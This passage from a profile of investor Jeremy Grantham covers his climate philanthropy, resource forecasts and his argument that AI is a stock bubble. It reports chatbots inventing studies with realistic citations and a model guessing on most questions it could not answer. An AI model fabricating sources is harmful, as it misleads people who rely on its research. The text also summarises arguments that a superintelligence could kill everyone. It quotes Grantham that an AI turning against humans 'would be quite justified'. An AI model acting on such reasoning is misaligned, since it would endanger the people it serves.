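Imperial College London opened its Grantham Institute in 2007. The college's undated page *The Grantham Foundation* describes the gift behind it as the largest private sum ever given to climate research in the UK, though a larger gift may have been made since. The institute now works on research, policy, education, innovation and communications, and it helps young climate companies as well as academics (Grantham Institute, 2026). The foundation gave it $2.5 million in 2024.

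The Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics followed in 2008, with the economist Nicholas Stern as chair. It studies the economics and politics of climate change, and its researchers built a public database of climate laws around the world. The institute received $3.3 million in 2024, more than the other institutes. The Grantham Centre for Sustainable Futures at Sheffield, Grantham's old university, received $1.0 million.

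Carnegie Medal of Philanthropy's *Grantham, Hanne and Jeremy* lists a related centre, the Divecha Centre for Climate Change at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, among the main programmes the couple support. The institute received $762,000 in 2024, bringing the total for the four universities to $7.5 million, or 11 percent of the foundation's grants.

Grantham became a CBE, a British honour ranking just below a knighthood, in 2016. He and Hannelore received the Carnegie Medal of Philanthropy in 2017.

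### "Time to Wake Up"

Grantham made his fullest case about resources in *Time to Wake Up* (2011), a quarterly letter in which he argued that the age of falling raw-material prices was over for good.

GMO had built an index of 33 commodities, from iron ore to pepper, weighted equally at the start. After inflation, it fell by 1.2 percent a year from 1900 to 2002, or about 70 percent in all. Miners had to dig deeper for poorer ore, but better technology more than made up for this. Then prices regained the whole century's loss in about eight years. Grantham mainly blamed China, which by then used 53 percent of the world's cement and 47 percent of its coal.

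Grantham applied the test he uses for bubbles to commodity prices. If iron ore had still been on its old downward trend, the chance of a price as high as that of February 2011 would have been one in 2.2 million. For copper, it would have been one in 17,000. He would have called shares that far above trend a bubble and waited for them to fall, but he concluded that the trend for these commodities had changed, as it had earlier for oil. He argued that mood can move share prices a long way, whereas commodities trade between professionals whose businesses depend on the price. But the odds show only that prices no longer fit the old trend, which could mean either a bubble or a new trend.

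Grantham cautioned that China might stumble and that better weather might bring food prices down. In July he wrote that people had the brains and inventiveness to solve the resource problem. *Can Jeremy Grantham Profit From Ecological Mayhem?*, a magazine profile from that summer, describes him ranking the dangers. He expected 50 difficult years for energy before people muddled through, and he expected metals to grow slowly scarcer forever.

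In March 2024 he reported that the index, which by then had 34 commodities, was around 65, with 1900 as 100. It had stood at 30 in 2002 and had returned to 100 three times since then, most recently in 2022. A basket bought in April 2011, when the index was near 100, would therefore have lost about a third of its value after inflation. But if the old decline had continued from 1900, the index would have been at about 22 in 2024, so prices were nearly three times as high as the old trend implied.

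Grantham was right that the long fall in prices had ended, but so far they have not kept rising as he predicted. He conceded that the index had at best been "wandering sideways". He still expects new highs within 20 years, because clean energy needs so much copper, nickel and cobalt. He doesn't expect everything to run short, and GMO's *Putin's Invasion Reminds Us That We Live in a Finite World* (2022) describes iron and aluminium as abundant enough to last thousands of years.

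### Soil, chemicals and births

Around 2018 Grantham toured conferences with a talk called "Race of Our Lives", in which he treated human population growth rather like a market bubble. He showed a chart of the world's population, which had tripled since his birth, and told investors that if it were a share price they would know to "panic and go short". He thought feeding 11.2 billion people, then the United Nations' median estimate for 2100, would be somewhere between hard and impossible even without climate change. Jonathan Foley, a climate scientist who then ran the research group Project Drawdown, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the subject needed discussing but was delicate, especially when Westerners raise it, because having children is a basic human right.

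The Granthams' argument centered on soil. In their pledge letter, they say that the world loses 1 percent of its soil a year and has "only 30 to 70 good crop years left", depending on the place. The lower figure fits the worst land they describe, which has a third of its soil left and would run out in 33 years if it lost 1 percent of the original amount each year. Land that still has most of its soil would last much longer, so the range is a poor guide to farming as a whole.

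By 2024 Grantham was more worried about too few births. In 2019 he had applauded falling fertility in rich countries, but now he warned that ageing workforces produce less and that pensioners consume a great deal. The number of 18-year-olds in Japan has fallen by more than half from its peak, and he thinks a similar fall would cause a major crisis in the United States. The two fears are compatible, since the world could be short of food while some countries are short of workers.

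Grantham wrote in 2024 that industry makes 350,000 chemicals, that companies and regulators have tested very few of them, and that nobody tests them in combination. Many are endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones, and he thinks they are making people and animals less fertile.

In his 2019 pledge letter, Grantham claimed that sperm counts had fallen to about a third of their prewar level and were dropping by 1.9 percent a year. He predicted that within 10 or 12 years the average couple would need medical help to conceive. Scientists dispute how far counts have fallen, partly because older studies used different methods and different groups of men. They also disagree about the causes. Even on Grantham's figures, counts would fall by only another fifth in 12 years, and he doesn't explain in the letter why the average couple would then need a doctor. Birth rates also depend on how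 many children people want, and he accepts that women have very reasonable grounds for delaying or avoiding motherhood.

The foundation calls toxicity "today's most neglected issue", but it labelled only $1.1 million of its 2024 grants, less than 2 percent, as environmental health. Some of the $6.8 million it gave for food and agriculture may also have funded work on pesticides.

### Conflicts of interest

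Jeff Gibbs's documentary *Planet of the Humans* criticises Grantham for promoting timber as an investment while he funded the Sierra Club's campaign against coal. Power stations can burn wood instead of coal, so closing coal plants might make forests more valuable. The foundation gave the Sierra Club $1 million in 2011 but nothing in 2024. That year, the three funds it held with "forestry" in their names were worth $2.6 million, about 0.3 percent of its assets. That is a very small holding if timber profits were the motive, though the figures don't cover Grantham's personal investments or those of GMO's clients.

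Grantham urges investment committees to sell fossil-fuel shares, and argues from 90 years of data that leaving out any one industry makes little difference to returns. But his foundation seems not to have sold its last holdings with EnCap, a Texas oil and gas investor, until 2024.

His influence on research is harder to judge. Grantham has spent years urging scientists to sound more alarmed about climate change, and he pays for three institutes that employ them. The universities hire the researchers, which gives them some protection, but he still gives millions of dollars a year and could stop. That could put pressure on the researchers, though it isn't evidence that he has changed any finding. Grantham sees his lack of scientific training as an advantage, because he can "question everything" without risking a career.

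## How did AI enter his writing after 2022, and what does he say about it?

Grantham has no training in AI, and he said so when the American television programme WealthTrack asked him about it in an interview broadcast on 30 June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. "This is not my specialty," he said, adding that his specialty was "to go out further than other people" (WealthTrack, *Jeremy Grantham’s Views on Climate Change, Bursting Market Bubbles and Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

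The Acquirer's Multiple, an investing website, transcribed part of his answer. Linked computers can all acquire whatever any one of them learns, an advantage Grantham thought they had had for 60 years. It hadn't mattered "because the computers were stupid", he said, but now they were becoming smart. He asked viewers to imagine a million devices with an IQ of 200 that all learn everything at the same time, and said he understood why people might then panic and try to destroy or limit them. He was certain that AI would far exceed human powers within decades, if society held together. He called its short-term effect on the stock market "utterly trivial" by comparison.

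Pringle (2023) reported in *Legendary investor Jeremy Grantham says the stock market has a 70% chance* that Grantham had cut his odds of a crash from 85 to 70 percent because of AI. He still expected the old bubble to deflate in the usual way for "a year or two", with a recession and falling profit margins, before AI had any real effect. In February 2024 he told ThinkAdvisor (2024) to expect at least a mild recession that year, disappointing profits and a tough year for shares. There was no recession, and the S&P 500 rose 23 percent in 2024.

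### A bubble within a bubble

Grantham first set out his market argument about AI in *The Great Paradox of the U.S. Market!*, a GMO paper from March 2024. He wrote that the 2021 bubble had been bursting normally until ChatGPT interrupted it, and that investors then inflated a second bubble, in a handful of AI shares, inside the first. He called this "totally unprecedented" and admitted that history might be a poor guide. His best guess was that the AI bubble would deflate, at least for a while, and that the original would then finish deflating. Later that year he told Benz and Lefkovitz that the two were "fairly distinct events, one merging almost into the other".

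The dates fit this account only loosely. The S&P 500 reached its low in mid-October 2022 and had gained about 14 percent by the time ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Grantham has also given two descriptions of what happened next. He told *Fortune* that the biggest technology companies lifted the market the day after ChatGPT appeared (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Legendary investor says the AI boom masks a deeper crisis*). But he told MoneyWeek's editor that the rest of the market drifted down for another ten months (Van Sickle, *Jeremy Grantham on long-term investing in a short-term market*). AI probably explains much of the rise in shares after 2022, but not why they stopped falling.

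Grantham also argues that great inventions tend to lose investors money at first. Everyone can see that the invention matters, so everyone invests, and the industry builds far more than it can sell at a profit. His favourite example is Amazon, whose shares rose 21-fold from the start of 1998 to their 1999 peak and then fell 92 percent. The company still went on to inherit what Grantham called "half the retail world".

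In February 2025 he made the same case, citing as an example Britain's nineteenth-century railways, which raised productivity while "everyone lost their shirts", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ever-Bearish Grantham Insists AI Is a Bubble Waiting to Pop* (2025).

### *Valuing AI*

GMO published *Valuing AI*, Grantham's longest piece on AI, on 28 January 2026. Grantham wrote the first part, and Edward Chancellor, the co-author of his memoir, wrote the second.

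Grantham called AI perhaps the most visibly impressive invention of the past 100 years, but he also found it unreliable. When he and his colleagues used chatbots to search the research on toxicity and fertility, the chatbots invented several studies with convenient results and realistic citations, and mixed them in with real ones. He expected AI to mature, as railways and the internet had, but only after a bust that would hurt the economy, profits and share prices. He gave no date for the bust, and wrote that the usual signs of a market top, such as a collapse in the most speculative shares, were "not yet evident".

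Chancellor compared AI with past manias under ten headings from a book by the investor Alasdair Nairn. The headings begin with extravagant but plausible claims and easy credit, continue through overinvestment and fraud, and end with a shakeout in which weak companies fail. He found most of them in the AI boom, though the shakeout had not yet happened and he saw only traces of fraud. He concluded that most investors would eventually be "nursing very large losses".

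He compares spending with income, noting that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $300 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2025. He put AI's total revenue for the year at less than $50 billion, against a trillion dollars or more of investment. OpenAI expected to lose $17 billion in 2026.

These numbers are already out of date. The same four companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Blood in the streets’*. Chancellor's hunch that the investment boom was close to its end was therefore premature at best. Revenue has probably grown a lot too. OpenAI (September 2026), in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, reported 1.2 billion weekly users, up by about half from the 800 million that Tech.eu (October 2025) gave in *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. But not all users pay, and revenue has to rise even further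 to justify the higher spending.

Chancellor suggested that AI might prove the greatest investment bubble of all time. As a share of the economy, AI investment is still smaller than Britain's railway boom was. Railway investment peaked at around 7 percent of national income in the 1840s, while Lichtenberg puts the four companies' 2026 budgets at roughly 2 percent of American GDP.

His doubts about the technology have held up least well. He cited Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said that the age of improving AI by making it bigger was over, and the mathematician Terence Tao, who doubted that existing tools could lead to genuine general intelligence. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 35-year-old problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). Grantham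 had written in January that if AI began to improve itself, the future could be "very interesting indeed". In November METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research (METR, November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

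His complaint about invented facts still applies to some of the best models. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026).

None of this shows that AI shares are worth their price. Grantham's argument assumes that the technology works, as the railways did, so progress in mathematics weakens Chancellor's doubts much more than it weakens Grantham's forecast.

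### Seven companies, one market

In interviews about his memoir in the spring and summer of 2026, Grantham added an argument about competition among the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). For years most of them dominated separate markets, such as online search or shopping, and earned very high profit margins, helped, he thinks, by weak enforcement of competition law. Now they are all pursuing AI. "We have gone from a monopoly world to a brutal competitive world," he said on the podcast Excess Returns, in remarks that Lichtenberg reported in May.

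Each company believes the winner will earn more than anyone ever has, and that spending too little is the main risk. Chancellor had compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company spends to protect itself and all end up spending too much. In 金融界's *GMO传奇大佬格兰桑犀利发问：AI迫使“七巨头”同场厮杀* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with the news service Breakingviews, Grantham asks in which market all the main players have ever made huge profits at once.

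This is a good question, but the seven companies are not all competing with one another. Nvidia sells chips to most of the others, so it profits from their spending for as long as they compete. Chancellor himself noted that Apple was not participating very actively.

Grantham also doubts that companies that use AI will profit from it for long. He compares it to GMO's first minicomputer, which gave the firm an advantage until its rivals bought one too. He told Van Sickle that in five or ten years AI will be "a cost of doing business", and firms without it will fall behind.

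Suppose two rivals each sell $100 million of goods a year at a cost of $90 million, for a margin of 10 percent. If AI cuts one firm's costs to $80 million, its margin doubles. Once the other firm has the same tool, both can cut prices to compete for customers. When the same goods sell for about $89 million, both firms are back to a margin of 10 percent, and their customers benefit from the lower prices.

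The example works only if the firms compete on price. Grantham conceded on Morningstar's podcast *The Long View* that this mechanism has been "slightly broken" in the twenty-first century, because monopoly has increased in every industry. AI might also let companies replace workers and keep the money they would have spent on wages. Chancellor quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who predicts that this will cause mass unemployment and "a huge rise in profits". So far the evidence is closer to Grantham's view. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than a year earlier.

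Lichtenberg gives the bulls' reply that two or three years of extra profit would still be worth a great deal to shareholders who sell in time, though Grantham's career suggests that few will.

### The danger to humanity

In *Valuing AI*, Grantham also considered what might happen if AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than people. He called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, "a chilling and very persuasive read". They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die, because nobody knows how to give such a system goals that are safe for people.

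Grantham gives three reasons for taking this seriously. People are biased towards optimism, which may once have helped them survive but now leads them to underrate the dangers of financial bubbles and climate change. More technologically advanced civilisations have crushed weaker ones throughout history, often casually. He also writes that in nature "no invasive species has yet made friendly allowances for other species".

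He then offers some hope that a greater intelligence might come to care more about other groups and even other species, as people have over the past century or so. But an AI that cared about other species could also be a threat to people, because it might conclude that humans are the biggest danger to life on Earth. He thinks it "would be quite justified", given how badly people have looked after air, water and soil.

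This is an argument by analogy, supported by a claim about psychology. If people do lean towards optimism, that is a reason to distrust comforting forecasts, including one's own, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. Pessimists can be wrong too, as Grantham has been several times about American shares since 2010.

The comparison with invasive species is weaker than it looks. Biologists generally call a species invasive only if it spreads and does harm, so we should expect none of them to be friendly. Many species that people carry to new places die out or settle in without doing harm. Conquest is a better comparison because it shows that the stronger side's intelligence does not by itself protect the weaker side. But conquerors wanted land, gold and labour, and invasive species compete for food and space because evolution shaped them to reproduce. Neither analogy shows whether a superintelligence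 would want anything that conflicts with human survival, which is the main point in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would, based on how developers train AI. Grantham recommends their book but doesn't go through this argument.

Grantham says investors shouldn't look to share prices for a warning about AI, because markets "very seldom even try to predict important change" and assume that today's conditions will last. Chancellor gives a different reason, citing an old market joke that you should always sell insurance against asteroids, because if one hits, nobody will be left to collect. For either reason, share prices could rise even if AI were dangerous.

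Grantham proposes no policy in the paper, though Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In a 2023 interview, he agreed with "the group that says they should be regulated", but thought regulating AI would be hard because humanity is not good at such things. In June 2026 he told Kiplinger he worried about whether AI "may eat our lunch or, in the end, destroy us all". That month he discussed with the podcaster Steven Bartlett whether AI could have something like a mother's instinct towards her baby, judging by the chapters in Video Highlight's *Billionaire's WARNING*.

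He was most specific on *The Long View* in mid-2026, when he complained of an "almost chronic lack of controls" on AI. He compared it to selling untested drugs and called AI "much more dangerous than any drug could be". He is right that American developers don't need the kind of approval that drug companies do, but California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, according to The Paypers (November 2026), *New York RAISE Act*. Grantham didn't call for a pause in any of these interviews.

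On the same podcast, Grantham connected the danger with the bubble. His example was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which was about to sell shares at a valuation of more than $1.7 trillion. He said that about 90 percent of the company's projections depended on its AI business, which he considered third-rate, and he put the chance of a crash at 90 percent or more. He argued that the price could be justified only if AI became so powerful that it put people's lives at severe risk, so "we should wish that it's hype."

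He leaves out the cases in between. AI could earn enough to justify high share prices by doing ordinary office work, without threatening anyone's life. It could also become dangerous while the companies that built it lost money, since competition can hold down profits without slowing the technology. His argument about the Magnificent Seven makes the second case quite plausible.

### The forecast so far

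Grantham grew more emphatic during 2026. In April he told Lichtenberg that the market was still less exuberant than in the dot-com boom, though he has put the chance that the AI bubble never bursts at "slim to none". In early June he told Kiplinger that the bubble was more or less at its peak and might burst "anytime from next Wednesday to a couple of years from now". By 25 June, the date of The Diary Of CEO's *Stock Market EMERGENCY* (2026), he was calling it the biggest bubble in history. The episode's full title describes the collapse as "weeks away", but according to Herald Business, Grantham said it would certainly come within a few years and possibly within days, weeks or months.

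One argument against Grantham, which the Miami Herald cites from the asset manager BlackRock, is that today's technology giants have real earnings and broad adoption, unlike many internet companies of the late 1990s. That is true of the largest companies, and it makes a fall of 92 percent much less likely for them. But it doesn't address Grantham's complaint that investors are paying a high price for unusually high profits. Some of those profits come from the boom. When a company buys Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports the profit at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. A cut in spending would therefore hurt Nvidia's earnings quickly.

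The bulls have so far been right about prices. Grantham wrote in March 2024 that no sustained rally had ever begun with the Shiller P/E at 34, except in the last stages of the Japanese and technology bubbles. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, rose nearly 70 percent from about 16,300 at that time to a peak of around 27,600 in October 2026.

Then it fell. On 5 November the index dropped 5.5 percent in a day, to about 12 percent below its record, The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026), *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* On 4 December the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, by the count of Xinhua (December 2026), *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...*

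This may be the start of the bust that Grantham expects, but it is much too small to prove him right. The Nasdaq would have to fall by another third to return to its level of March 2024. To explain the delay, he told Excess Returns that without AI spending the United States would have had a minor recession in 2023 and shares would have fallen by around 25 percent. That is possible, but nobody can check it, and it excuses a forecast that failed.

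His advice on where else to invest has done better, at least since early 2025, when he said that foreign shares were reasonably priced. By the figures he gave Van Sickle, the S&P 500 gained 23 percent between the start of 2025 and July 2026, while emerging markets gained 60 percent and European value shares 45 percent.

Grantham doesn't claim to know what will end the bubble. "Who knows?" he told Kiplinger, adding that it wouldn't take much disappointment. His GMO colleagues Inker and Pease ask in *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, part of the firm's letter for the third quarter of 2026, whether a growing supply of shares could be the trigger, even if demand for AI holds up. When companies sell a lot of new shares, investors have to find the money to buy them and may sell other shares to do so. SpaceX alone planned to raise $75 billion.
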